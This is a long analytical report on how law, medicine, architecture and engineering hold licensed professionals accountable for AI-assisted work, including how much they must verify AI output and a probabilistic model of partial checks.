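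The company's supporters can also point to the pilot's aim of helping patients who struggle to get renewals because of provider shortages and cost (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The disagreement is partly about what to compare the system with. It probably looks worse than a careful reassessment but may look better than an automatic renewal or a missed dose. The data so far can't settle this, since the state reported in spring that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

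Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The state has since formed a working group with the medical board. Software that decides on a renewal itself would seem to fail the FDA's third criterion, which requires a recommendation to a health professional. But federal regulators have not intervened, and the same Associated Press story reports that the FDA has signalled no plan to do so.

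Doctors were still reviewing every renewal seven months after the launch. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026. Utah could extend it once, by up to a year, and presumably did, because Nonalgorithmic described the service as still operating on November 19. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests patients made between January and September, but that figure doesn't show how many of the completed renewals a doctor had approved first.

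In July 2026, Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, a letter from 11 organisations to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), asked for boards to require records of what the AI relied on, what it recommended and how a clinician responded. The FSMB had already set up a group to draft guidelines on AI that works with little or no supervision (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup on Regulation*, 2026).

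The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* instead proposes a "board of autonomous medical practice" to license AI providers. Suspending an AI system's licence could interrupt care for all its patients in the state on the same day, while a doctor's suspension stops only one person from practising.

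## Architects: responsible control and the seal

An American architect takes responsibility for a drawing by sealing it, even if someone else drew it. Licensing laws let her seal it only if she had responsible control over the work, meaning that she knew enough about it and directed it enough. Legislators wrote this requirement long before generative AI, with human drafters in mind, so it is less clear how much she must know about a drawing that software produced.

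### When an architect may seal a document

Each state sets its own binding rules on seals. The National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), an association of 55 state and territorial licensing boards, publishes a model law and regulations that are not binding until a state adopts them. NCARB's *Resolutions to be Acted Upon* (2023) sets out a model rule that allows an architect to seal documents prepared by her or by individuals under her responsible control. She may also seal another architect's work if she has reviewed it and integrated it into her own, but she must keep records showing how she did so.

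Employees without a licence can therefore do much of the drawing. The model law doesn't treat this as unlicensed practice as long as an architect has responsible control. Iowa's binding rule uses stricter wording. According to the Iowa Legislature (2025), an architect may seal only work for which she has "direct professional knowledge and direct supervisory control". The rule deals separately with work by consultants who hold their own professional licences.

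These rules forbid "plan stamping", in which an architect seals drawings that others made without her involvement. In April 2026 the Kentucky Board of Architects (2026) considered architects' complaints about emails in which unlicensed people offered "code-compliant plans for stamping and sealing". The board voted to send cease-and-desist letters and refer the cases to the state's Attorney General. An architect who accepted such an offer would break the model rule even if the plans were excellent, because nobody under her control had prepared them.

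AI-generated drawings don't fit the model rule neatly. Software is neither an architect nor an "individual" in the ordinary sense, so an AI-generated drawing presumably has to count as the work of the person who used the tool, as a drawing made with ordinary drafting software does. That seems workable, but it has an odd effect on records. The model rule requires an architect to document her review when she integrates a stair that another architect designed, but not when she takes the same stair from an AI tool, even though no other licensed person has worked on it.

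### How much the architect must know

Until 2022, the model law used the term "responsible charge", which meant having as much control over a project's development and execution, and as much "detailed professional knowledge" of both, as architects ordinarily have when they meet the standard of care. In June 2022, NCARB's members voted 53 to 1 to replace it with "responsible control". An architect now needs "ultimate authority" over the design and technical decisions behind the documents, and the knowledge and ability to "oversee, delegate, and integrate" those decisions. The architect must still meet the standard of care.

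The members voted five months before the release of ChatGPT, but the new wording suits AI better than the old. An architect who directs a tool and checks its drawings could plausibly have ultimate authority and the ability to oversee the work. She would find it harder to claim detailed knowledge of how the design developed if the tool produced it in two minutes.

Some state texts keep the older idea. Massachusetts has defined responsible control as control over technical documents, and detailed knowledge of their content, "during their preparation". On a strict reading, an architect who first reviews an AI-generated drawing after it is finished does not meet this definition.

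Mississippi's licensing board thought NCARB's new definition was too vague to enforce. In 2023 it proposed a footnote suggesting that states could add three requirements. First, the architect or her employee would need direct contact with the client. Second, the architect would have to be involved before the documents were complete and review the final versions. Third, "mere review" of work by people she didn't employ would not count as responsible control. Mississippi pointed out that it and three other states already had some or all of these requirements. NCARB's directors voted 14 to 0 to oppose the footnote, arguing that it would reduce flexibility and encourage states to adopt different rules.

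Both sides made a valid point that applies to AI, though neither was discussing it. A flexible definition can accommodate new tools without a new vote every few years. But two architects could interpret "oversee" differently, and one who looks only briefly at an AI-generated drawing may sincerely believe that she has overseen it.

Florida's rule lists evidence that can prove *Responsible Supervising Control*, including design sketches from various stages, records of meetings, research done for the project, and notes of reviews and corrections. The evidence must show control across the whole project. An architect who generated a full set of drawings in an afternoon with an AI tool would have few sketches to show, though she could keep her instructions to the tool and her corrections.

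### NCARB's plan to reconsider the definition

NCARB's directors adopted an advisory statement on AI in 2024, after 150 licensing board members discussed it at a workshop. The trade magazine Building Enclosure reprinted the statement in *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*. Workshop participants disagreed about how regulators should engage with AI, but they came close to a consensus that any regulation must keep the licensed architect in responsible control and accountable for everything under their seal. NCARB declined to evaluate particular tools because it considers that outside its expertise.

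NCARB also planned to reassess whether the "parameters" of responsible control suit AI tools and, separately, to look at best practices, including whether architects should disclose their use of AI and the data behind it. An undated NCARB survey of webinar attendees asked whether the current definition "adequately allows" architects to use AI. That question doesn't address whether the definition requires architects to check the tools closely enough. An architect could answer yes because the definition leaves her free to use AI, even if a regulator worries that it demands too little checking.

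The reassessment does not seem to have changed the definition. NCARB needs the votes of at least 28 member boards to amend its model law. The California Architects Board's *Board Meeting* (2026) papers for May list the three resolutions for NCARB's June 2026 meeting. They concerned an agreement with the British regulator to recognise each other's architects, tidying up old policies, and access to NCARB's certificate. The next annual meeting is in June 2027.

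State boards can act without waiting for NCARB, but those that have discussed AI are still at an early stage. The Texas Board of Architectural Examiners discussed AI at length in February 2026, including the duty to seal drawings, disclosure and errors, according to the minutes in its *Board Meeting Agenda* (2026). The members agreed to add the professions' use of AI to the trends in their strategic plan, and also added "Adapting Current Sealing Requirements to Emerging Technologies".

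The second addition mainly responded to three-dimensional digital models rather than AI. One member described a project in which the architect sealed a basic set of flat drawings for the building permit but gave the contractor a digital model. The members wanted to know how to seal such a model, and when a contractor who adds information to it starts to practise architecture. AI could make this problem worse, since a tool could alter a model after the architect has checked it. One member also asked whether architects should have to take training in AI, as they already do in accessibility and sustainability. The board's executive director replied that Texas law does not address this.

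The California Architects Board reports that in November 2025 it heard from a former chief counsel of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles about regulating new technologies. Woolston (2026), in *NJ Panel Advances Bill Creating AI Rules For Licensed Pros*, reports that a New Jersey legislative committee advanced a bill in May 2026 for a model policy on generative AI that would cover licensed professionals across the state.

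### What the professional institutes advise

The American Institute of Architects (AIA) is a membership association and can't revoke anyone's licence. But its code of ethics binds its members and forbids them to seal work over which they lack responsible control. The AIA's two texts on AI are only advisory. Its *Position Statement* encourages architects to explore AI and calls for "responsible oversight", but doesn't mention seals or responsible control.

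AIA's *Guidance for the Responsible Use of AI by Architecture and Design Firms* (2025) is more specific. It says that architects remain accountable for everything they produce with AI's help, and that qualified professionals must review and validate "all" AI output. This seems to rule out checking only a sample. The guidance doesn't require the reviewer to be the architect who seals the document or specify what to check the output against. A firm could follow it by having one architect validate a drawing and another seal it, but state law would still require the second architect to have responsible control.

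The guidance also advises architects to tell clients when and how they use AI, and to expect the same disclosure from the consultants they hire. Disclosure by consultants is useful because a structural engineer's drawing may look the same whether or not AI helped to produce it. The AIA expects some clients to bring their own AI systems and wants architects to keep "appropriate professional authority" when they do. A client who brings a finished AI-generated plan and wants it sealed is asking for something close to plan stamping. The architect could use the plan to understand what the client wants, but would have to develop the design herself or have it developed under her control.

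In Canada, provincial regulators license architects, and the Royal Architectural Institute of Canada (RAIC) can only advise. Its statement on AI commits it to developing guidance on judgment, disclosure, authorship and risk. The statement emphasizes that junior staff should still develop judgment through mentoring and practice. This matters for the seal because an architect who has never worked out a stair by hand may find it harder to spot errors in one generated by AI. The AIA's position statement also mentions risks to people early in their careers.

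British architects don't seal drawings. Those on the register must follow the code of their regulator, the Architects Registration Board, which can remove them for serious misconduct or incompetence. The Royal Institute of British Architects has a separate code that binds its members, and the professional body for chartered surveyors has set them a mandatory AI standard. But a person who never uses the protected title of architect could design a building with AI without answering to either architects' body.

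### An engineer who sealed AI-drafted work

American engineers also seal their work, and the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has considered how this applies when they use AI. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, its advisory opinion, concerns an experienced environmental engineer who had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts had retired, so the engineer used AI to write first drafts of both.

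The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, and sealed it as a draft, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found that some dimensions didn't line up and that the plans left out safety features required by local regulations.

The ethics board accepted that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control, but criticised the engineer for putting the client's information into an open tool without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It found that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge (the term engineers still use) over the plans before sealing them, though it did not consider using AI for the plans unethical in itself.

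The board compared the tool to an intern. An engineer should first set the guidelines and constraints, then challenge the tool's recommendations and make sure she understands the result. She should give AI-generated technical work at least as much scrutiny as a person's. The board also cited the NSPE's definition of responsible charge, which requires active engagement "from conception to completion". Reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in the design, does not meet that definition. This standard is close to what Mississippi wanted for architects.

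The engineer in the AI case had the relevant experience, but that was not enough, because the engineer didn't apply it to the plans. In an earlier case, by contrast, the board had criticised an engineer who, after buying a CD-ROM that promised point-and-click highway design, offered services in which he had no experience.

The opinion has two weaknesses. The board reasonably treated the errors as evidence that the review was inadequate, but a cursory review would have been just as inadequate if the plans had been correct. The board is also inconsistent about disclosure. It finds in its discussion that AI shaped the documents so much that the engineer should have disclosed its use, but it concludes that there is no duty to disclose unless the contract requires it, and recommends only that disclosure be considered.

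Some engineering regulators have gone further than the architects' boards. In July 2025 North Carolina's engineering board issued *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, which require licensees to keep responsible charge over all aspects of AI-assisted work and "complete oversight of all data inputs". An engineer can control what she enters into a tool but usually can't inspect its training data, so she can realistically meet the second requirement only for her own inputs. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors has been more cautious. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), it sent licensees a national position statement on AI but noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

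### A stair and a code study

Suppose an architect is converting the third floor of an office building. She asks an AI tool to lay out an exit stair and write a code study, a document showing how a design meets the building code. The tool assumes that 120 people will rely on the stair. If the code requires 0.3 inches of width per person (a figure chosen for illustration), the stair must be at least 36 inches wide. The tool draws the stair 44 inches wide and writes in the code study that it complies.

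The client, however, plans to use part of the floor for training, and 180 people will rely on the stair, so it should be at least 54 inches wide. The architect won't find the error by comparing the drawing with the code study, because both depend on the same wrong number. She has to check that number against the client's plans for the floor.

The width is only one of the things she needs to know before she seals the drawing.

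| What the architect must know | Does it appear in the AI's work? | What she can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Height and depth of the steps, width, headroom, handrails | Yes, on the drawing | The limits in the building code |
| How many people will rely on the stair | Yes, as a number in the code study | The client's plans for the floor |
| Which edition of the code applies, and which local amendments | The study may name the edition but miss an amendment | The local building department's published rules |
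| Whether the floor needs another stair, and how far away | Not if the tool missed the requirement | The code's rules on exits and the full floor plan |
| Whether a beam or duct will cut into the headroom or the fire-resistant walls | Probably not | The structural and mechanical engineers' drawings |
| Where people go when they reach the bottom | Not on a drawing of the third floor | The ground-floor plan and the site |

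The first two items are fairly quick to check once she knows where to look. The others are harder because they involve possible omissions, like the safety features missing from the engineer's plans. She could measure every line of the stair correctly and still not notice that the floor needs a second stair. The building department may catch the omission when it reviews the plans, but she is accountable for the drawing either way.

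The architect doesn't have to do all of this work herself. An employee can measure the steps, and the mechanical engineer can confirm where the ducts run. But somebody has to combine the answers, and under NCARB's definition the architect must at least be able to do so. Having the engineer's drawing won't help her if she can't tell whether a duct through the stair's wall is a problem.

It would help an architect to write down the main requirements before she opens the AI's code study: how many people the building will hold, how many exits it needs, and which code and amendments apply. She could then compare the study with her own independent list and more easily notice a requirement the tool missed. The list would also be evidence that she directed the work from the start, which could matter in a state like Florida.

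Suppose instead that she asks the tool for a stair without giving any constraints, then checks every item in the table afterwards and corrects the width. Under NCARB's definition, she could probably seal the drawing, since she had authority over the design and knew enough to integrate it with the rest of the building. The Massachusetts wording might not allow this, because she had little control while the tool prepared the drawing. An engineer in her position might also fail the NSPE's test, although the stair would be just as safe.

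## What the four sets of rules share and leave undefined

An architect who seals an AI-generated drawing of a stair takes on much the same responsibility as a lawyer who signs an AI-drafted brief. The rules in the four fields differ more on who may check the work, whom to tell that AI was used, and what records to keep.

| | Lawyers in court | Judges | Doctors | Architects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
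| Who answers | Everyone who signs the filing | The judge who issues the ruling | The treating doctor | The architect who seals the document |
| By what act | Signature | Personal decision | Independent clinical judgment | Seal |
| What check | Federal Rule 11: a reasonable inquiry. Florida: authorities exist and are accurately cited | English guidance (advisory): check AI information before relying on it, and read the underlying documents | FSMB (advisory): have a reason for following or rejecting the advice. Texas: review all AI-made records | State law: responsible control. AIA (advisory): review and validate all AI output |
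| Who may check | California: the responsible lawyer personally. One Colorado judge: "the filer or another human" | England: the responsible judge | Usually the treating doctor. California, for messages to patients: a licensed or certified professional | Employees and consultants can help, but the sealing architect must have control |
| Disclosure of AI use | Northern District of Texas: required. Florida and New York's state policy: not required | England: not generally required. US federal guidance (advisory): consider it | Texas: tell patients. California: tell patients unless a professional reviewed the message | AIA (advisory): tell clients |
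| Record | Some courts: a certificate. Elsewhere: usually none | Usually none | FSMB (advisory): how the doctor used the AI's result, and her reasons if she rejected it | Florida: evidence of control across the project, with or without AI |
| Penalty | Fine, costs, rejected filing or professional discipline | Reversal on appeal, possibly discipline | Discipline by the medical board; in Texas, civil penalties too | Discipline by the licensing board |

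All four fields make a named person answer for AI-assisted work, and that person has to meet the same standard as before. The FSMB holds that a tool may change how doctors fulfill their responsibilities, but not the responsibilities themselves. In the New York Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), the system's advisory committee on AI took the same view of court filings. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is the clearest exception, since it shields the doctor named on a prescription renewal from licensing action. Each field also has guidance calling for someone to review the AI's output, though for architects that explicit instruction is only advisory.

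Record-keeping can vary even within one court system. New York's courts keep the prompts that judges and staff type into AI tools and can audit or disclose them, as Williams notes. The courts' model rule for filings doesn't require lawyers to keep their prompts.

Professionals mostly have to decide for themselves how much to review. Utah's agreement fixes the share of renewals that doctors must check, but most other texts rely on words like "reasonable", "careful" and "appropriate". None of the main texts sets an error rate above which a professional should check everything or stop using the tool. They also require little proof of review. For example, a signature under New York's model rule doesn't help a judge tell whether the signer spent an hour checking the work or only glanced at it.

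### The evidence that New York's rules assume

Williams, who works at a New York appeal court and the University at Buffalo, examined this gap in July 2026. He set out to analyse every document on competence and verification that binds or guides people in the state's justice system. He included national texts only where New York's documents incorporate them, such as the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512. His list has ten entries, including the court rule on filings, the internal policy for judges and staff, bar association reports and training courses for lawyers. He left out other duties, such as confidentiality.

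This selection rule made it harder for him to pick only documents that suited his argument. But he studied only one state, to keep the analysis manageable, and he acknowledges that other states' guidance has different emphases. New York has about 193,500 resident lawyers, more than any other state, so the problem he describes would matter even if it existed only there.

The documents impose three main duties: to understand the tool, to verify its output in proportion to the tool and the task, and to review the filing and certify it. Williams matches each duty to a concept from research on how people use automation. A lawyer who understands a tool is "calibrated", meaning her confidence in it matches what it can do. To verify in proportion, she needs to know which tasks it does well and which badly. When she reviews the output, she decides whether to rely on it. Together these amount to appropriate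 reliance, which means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers measure how often people do each.

Suppose a lawyer uses one tool both to summarise witness interviews and to draft legal arguments. If she knew that it got one summary in 200 seriously wrong but misdescribed one in ten of the cases in its arguments, she would spend most of her checking time on the arguments. She would also want to know how serious the errors tend to be and how likely she is to notice them. Williams argues that nobody has gathered this evidence for legal AI. Without it, she has to either check everything or guess which parts to check.

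His claim that all three duties depend on such evidence is strongest for proportional verification. A lawyer who looks up and reads every case in her brief doesn't need to know how often the tool invents cases, and Williams accepts that citation checking is a well-defined task. The lawyer needs the figures mainly to justify checking less, or to learn where to look for errors that a citation check can't find, such as omissions.

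Williams cites one study in which general-purpose models answered 58–82% of case-law questions incorrectly, and another in which commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries. These studies covered a few tools at one point in time, and they didn't assess how serious the errors were or how easily a lawyer would spot them. A lawyer therefore can't learn from them how often her current tool gets her kind of task wrong.

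Lawyers have much better evidence for software that searches large document collections for material relevant to a lawsuit. They can label a sample themselves and see how many relevant documents the software missed, and courts have accepted such measurements for over a decade. Williams thinks this approach won't transfer easily to AI-written text, because each generated document is unique and "statistical methods do not apply". That goes too far, since an error rate can show how often a tool gets a certain kind of brief wrong, even though it can't prove that a particular brief is right. Williams himself asks for error rates by task.

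### Procedure in place of evidence

New York's institutions know that they lack this evidence. According to Williams, lawyers are trained to ask whether a tool has a known error rate, but the State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks aren't available. He argues that institutions have responded with procedures such as written policies, mandatory training, human review and small pilots. These can show that people followed the right steps, but not how many errors the steps catch.

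The state's policy for judges and court staff, for example, warns that general-purpose AI programs are unsuitable for legal research and legal writing, yet the first list of approved tools included ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Approval means only that a product is technologically safe. It "does not necessarily mean" that the product suits a particular task, so a judge must still work out what she can use an approved tool for.

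The New York Unified Court System also tested Copilot Chat for two months with more than 200 judges and employees, and reported that the vast majority of the feedback so far was positive. This feedback helps show whether people want the tool, but users who failed to notice an invented case would probably also rate it positively.

Advice to legal aid organisations has a similar problem. It recommends tracking the percentage of AI outputs that staff accept on first review, but Williams points out that a high percentage could mean either that the tool is reliable or that the reviewers are lenient. An organisation could tell the difference by planting known errors in some outputs, but someone would have to design and run that test. Williams thinks legal aid clinics and trial judges shouldn't have to measure AI reliability. At least one New York judge has already improvised experiments on an AI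 tool while deciding a dispute.

He argues less convincingly from *Withers* that a written verification policy doesn't establish how much verification a tool and task need. The partner in that case had ignored her firm's policy. A precise error rate might have prompted her to check, but following the policy would have prevented the problem. Many of the sanctioned lawyers also looked nothing up, so better evidence would mostly help those who already try to check.

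### The case for open standards

Some of the bodies that wrote these rules left them open on purpose. The New York City Bar Association's ethics committee expected its own summary of AI tools to go out of date quickly. It also rejected a State Bar task force's recommendation to adopt new rules for generative AI, according to Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2024-5*. The committee feared that such rules "could stymie developments", as The Daily Record quotes it. Warren, by contrast, argues that rapid releases make practical guidance more necessary, noting that OpenAI had only just launched GPT-4o when the committee wrote its opinion. But if the committee had based a checking requirement on GPT-4o's error rate, that requirement would now be obsolete.

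Assembly Bill 8546, now before New York's legislature, shows how a more specific rule can go wrong. It would require every filing drafted with generative AI to include a separate affidavit that discloses the use of AI and certifies that a human has verified the generated content. Paykin (2026), in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, objects that the bill's definition of generative AI would cover grammar checkers, the software that makes scanned exhibits searchable, and even a phone's calendar. He adds that courts can amend their own rules as technology changes, whereas a statute would lock the requirement into law. These are good objections to the bill's definition and form, but they don't show that clearer advice on how much to check would fail.

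A stronger argument is that courts have always worked out professional duties case by case. In January 2026, a New York appeals court used an existing rule on frivolous conduct to fine a lawyer and a litigant over 23 fabricated cases in *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*. Paykin concludes from this and similar cases that the existing rules work. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) also finds existing duties sufficient for sanctions, though it notes that outcomes depend on the facts. In *United States v. Cohen*, for example, a lawyer relied on fake citations his client had got from Google's Bard, but the judge imposed no sanctions because bad faith was not established.

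Courts have settled a fair amount in this way since 2023. California lawyers now know they can't leave reading cases to a paralegal, and Delaware firms know a good policy can protect them. But a judge who sanctions a lawyer for checking nothing doesn't have to decide how much checking would have been enough. Courts are even less likely to set that standard for contract summaries, because a bad summary usually reaches a judge only if it causes an expensive dispute.

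Fixed checklists can also discourage further checking. If a rule required lawyers only to confirm that each case exists, some would check nothing else. Richard Rollo's corrected brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* would have passed that test, even though it still misdescribed the law. A word like "reasonable" lets a judge expect more when the stakes are higher or the tool has a known weakness.

The defenders of open standards seem right about the rules, and Williams seems right about the evidence. Their positions are compatible because courts could keep requiring a reasonable inquiry while an independent body published up-to-date error rates for particular tools and tasks. Williams's proposed testing system would supply these rates but let others decide what rate is acceptable. Lawyers would then have a better idea of what counts as a reasonable inquiry, and the rule would not need rewriting after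 each new model.

### Medicine and architecture

Doctors have duties much like those Williams found in New York. The FSMB expects them to know enough about a tool's design and training data to assess its reliability. It also recommends that medical boards scrutinise doctors more closely when a tool's function is closer to practising medicine.

But doctors sometimes have evidence that lawyers lack. A radiologist whose software went through the FDA's review as a medical device can start from its test results. These results cover only part of appropriate reliance, because the software's accuracy doesn't show how often a doctor will notice its errors.

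Many tools don't go through this review, including the decision support software that Congress exempted. For those tools, a doctor largely has to trust the maker's account of its testing. One product can combine device and non-device functions, as the FDA notes, so a doctor may be using reviewed and unreviewed software on the same screen.

The contrast with law has also narrowed. The FDA's January 2026 changes let more products reach the market without prior review, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026). Williams's finding probably applies to much of this exempt software and to general-purpose chatbots, but much less to a device that analyses X-rays.

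It is harder to judge how far the finding applies to architecture, where nobody seems to have done a similar study. Architects' design software has no regulator like the FDA, and NCARB has declined to evaluate particular tools. As in New York, users have to find out how reliable the tools are.

Some of this evidence would be easier to gather in architecture than in law, because a stair is usually either wide enough for the building code or not, while lawyers can disagree about whether an argument is sound. A tester could give an AI tool 300 floor plans with known answers and count how many stairs it drew too narrow. It would be harder to test whether the tool detects a local code amendment or a conflict with another engineer's drawings.

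Error rates would matter less where the rules require a person's involvement as well as a correct result. A judge could not delegate a decision even to a flawless tool, and relying on one might not satisfy Massachusetts' definition of responsible control.

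## What a check of an AI draft can prove

A lawyer who looks up five of the 40 statements in an AI-drafted brief and finds all five correct has learned a little about the other 35, but almost nothing about what the brief leaves out. She could learn more about the brief's accuracy by checking more statements, but that would not help her find omissions.

### Why reading a draft does not reveal omissions

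Suppose a lawyer in Buffalo asks an AI tool for a brief on whether a landlord should have known about a broken step. Every case the brief cites is real and accurately described, but they all come from appeal judges in New York City. Trial judges in Buffalo have to follow a different branch of the state's appeal court, which decided the point the other way last year. The lawyer could look up every citation and find nothing wrong. To find the missing decision, she would have to search that branch's rulings herself, repeating the research she had given to the tool.

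Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot catch such errors "even in principle". That is slightly too strong, because a specialist who remembered last year's decision would notice that the brief omitted it. But the specialist would be comparing the brief with research they had already done.

Suppose a patient with a cough and shortness of breath mentions that one calf has been sore since a long flight. The AI-written note accurately records the cough and breathlessness but omits the sore calf. The next doctor to read it has less reason to suspect a blood clot, and only the recording, the patient or the first doctor's memory could supply the missing symptom. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three audits of AI-written notes cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). A larger evaluation, described in *AI health literacy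 as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invented-content rate of 1.47%.

A good note is shorter than the conversation, so a missing fact is not always an error. Doctors' own notes are also incomplete. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

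An architect can have the same problem with a building code. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, put 100 open-ended questions about Hong Kong's fire code to AI models. One concerned a restaurant for 80 people whose main exit door swings inward to keep the sidewalk clear. According to the reference answer, the door must swing outward and open without a key, and the owner could add a small vestibule to protect the sidewalk as long as the exit keeps its required clear width. If an AI model recommended only an outward-swinging door and a vestibule, both recommendations would be correct, but an architect who checked only those two points could still approve a vestibule that made the exit too narrow. She would have to read the code's rules on exits to find the missing condition.

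The architects and fire engineers who graded the answers could mark one down for omitting critical information partly because they had a reference answer to compare it with. Even so, they disagreed so much on 32 of the questions that the researchers dropped those questions. On the rest, the five models they graded averaged between 57 and 66 out of 100 for accuracy and between 67 and 79 for clarity. None of these models is current, but a newer one could also give a clear but incomplete answer.

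One remedy is to list what the draft should contain before looking at it. Fox and colleagues found that AI checkers did little better than chance when they judged a note as a whole, but improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each in the note. An architect's own list of code requirements works the same way, but writing it takes some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

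Lawyers can check for relevant documents that search software missed by randomly sampling the ones it rejected. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites cases in which courts discuss this check, called an elusion test. The test can't reveal what a brief omits, because lawyers would have to sample from nearly every decision ever published and would almost certainly miss the one that mattered.

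### How much a partial check proves

For errors that do appear in the text, *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how much confidence a partial check justifies. In its model, a document has n checkable statements, all of which are true if the document is sound and f of which are false if it is unsound. A checker examines b statements chosen at random and passes the document if none of those is false.

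A sound document always passes. An unsound one passes only if the checker happens to choose none of the false statements. There are C(n, b) ways to choose b statements from n, and C(n − f, b) of them avoid every false one. The chance of missing every error is therefore:

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

If a brief contains 40 statements, two of them false, and a lawyer checks five, she can choose the five in 658,008 ways. Of these, 501,942 miss both errors, so q is about 0.76.

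The lawyer wants to know how likely the brief is to be sound now that it has passed. That depends on p, the probability that it was sound before she checked anything. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the predictive value of a pass:

predictive value = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If p is 0.5, the answer is about 0.57. Of 1,000 such briefs, 500 would be sound, and all of those would pass. About 381 of the 500 unsound briefs would also pass, so only about 57% of the briefs that pass would be sound. If she had started 90% confident, the check would have raised her confidence only to about 92%.

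To reach a predictive value of 0.8 from the same even odds, she needs q to be 0.25 or less. If she checks 20 of the 40 statements, the brief passes only if both errors are among the other 20, which has a probability of (20 × 19) / (40 × 39), or about 0.24. If the brief had 80 statements and still two errors, she would have to check 40.

| Statements in the document, two of them false | Checks needed for a predictive value of 0.8 | Checks needed for 0.9 |
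|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 40 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 40 | 53 |

The target for predictive value depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak show that relying on a document makes sense only if the predictive value is at least L / (V + L), where V is the benefit of relying on a sound document and L is the loss from relying on an unsound one. The target is 0.8 if an unsound brief would harm the client four times as much as a sound one would help, and 0.9 if it would harm the client nine times as much.

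A fixed number of checks therefore proves less as documents get longer, unless the number of errors grows too. Liu and colleagues found that the number of citations per filing is rising. A law clerk who always looks up five citations may learn less about each brief than they did a few years ago.

### Tests and assumptions

Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on FEVEROUS, a public collection of claims that people have labelled according to whether evidence supports them. They assembled thousands of artificial documents from these claims and simulated reviewing each document 20 times. When each unsound document contained two unsupported claims and each review checked five claims, lengthening the documents from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of unsound documents that passed from 22% to 88%. The predictive value of a pass fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Results were almost the same on a second collection,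 FEVER.

When a fifth of the claims in an unsound document were false regardless of its length, the predictive value fell only from 0.82 to 0.76. So a partial check is least informative when a long document is almost entirely correct.

These tests confirm the arithmetic, but they don't show how well the model describes real AI drafts. The simulated checker used the labels, so it never made a mistake, and it chose claims at random, as the formula assumes. A lawyer would probably start with the statements that looked doubtful. She would do better than the formula predicts if errors tend to look doubtful, but worse if they look convincing, as the invented quotations in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen* apparently did to the lawyer who filed them.

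The model also gives all statements equal weight, although an invented case matters more than a wrong date. It covers only statements in the document, so the Buffalo lawyer's brief could pass a perfect check and still omit the decision that loses her the case.

### Reading everything but missing some errors

Many of the rules for court filings require lawyers to check every citation, so their main risk is overlooking an error they have read. Bańka and Chudziak don't model this, but their formula is easy to extend. Suppose the lawyer reads everything and has a probability r of catching each error. If catching one error doesn't affect her chance of catching another, the chance that she misses all f of them is:

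q = (1 − r)^f

With two errors and r at 0.5, q is 0.25, and a pass again has a predictive value of 0.8 if p is 0.5. Reading all 40 statements and catching half the errors is therefore about as informative as checking 20 of them perfectly. The predictive value rises to 0.99 if r is 0.9 and falls to about 0.67 if r is 0.3, which is roughly the rate at which doctors caught planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages in one study that Fox and colleagues cite. If the only error is an omission that she has a one-in-ten chance of noticing, the value is 0.53, compared with 0.5 if she doesn't read the document at all.

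The independence assumption probably overstates how much a pass proves. A tired reader tends to miss several errors, and a reader who misunderstands a point of law will miss every error that depends on it. Suppose the lawyer reads carefully half the time, catching 90% of errors, and skims the other half, catching 10%. She still catches half of all errors on average, but her chance of missing both errors in a brief rises from 0.25 to 0.41. The predictive value of a pass falls from 0.8 to about 0.71.

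### The contract sample

The same formula applies to the American Bar Association's example of a lawyer who tests a tool on some contracts before relying on its summaries of the rest. Suppose a batch of 500 summaries is equally likely to contain no faulty summaries or five. If the lawyer checks 50 and finds no faults, the probability that the whole batch is sound rises from 50% to only about 63%. It would reach 80% only if she checked about 120 and found no faults in them.

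But she may only need to know that the tool isn't often wrong. Suppose it is equally likely that the tool makes no errors or that it gets a tenth of its summaries wrong. If she checks its summaries of 20 contracts and finds no errors, she can be about 89% confident that it makes none. The test gives good evidence against frequent errors but weak evidence against rare ones, so it suits work where the client could tolerate a few mistakes.

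Because the test also covers omissions, it can be worth more than reading all 500 summaries without opening the contracts.

### The verification-value paradox

Checking may take up much of the time that AI saves. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that for lawyers, checking often takes up nearly all of that time. He defines the net value of an AI tool as the efficiency gain minus the effort of checking its output by hand. AI models have no built-in connection to the facts, and users can't see how a model reached its answer. Lawyers have strict duties of honesty, so they have to verify whatever the model produces. More important work needs more checking, which leaves a net value that is "often negligible". He doesn't think automated checking solves the problem, since the checking software may have the same flaws.

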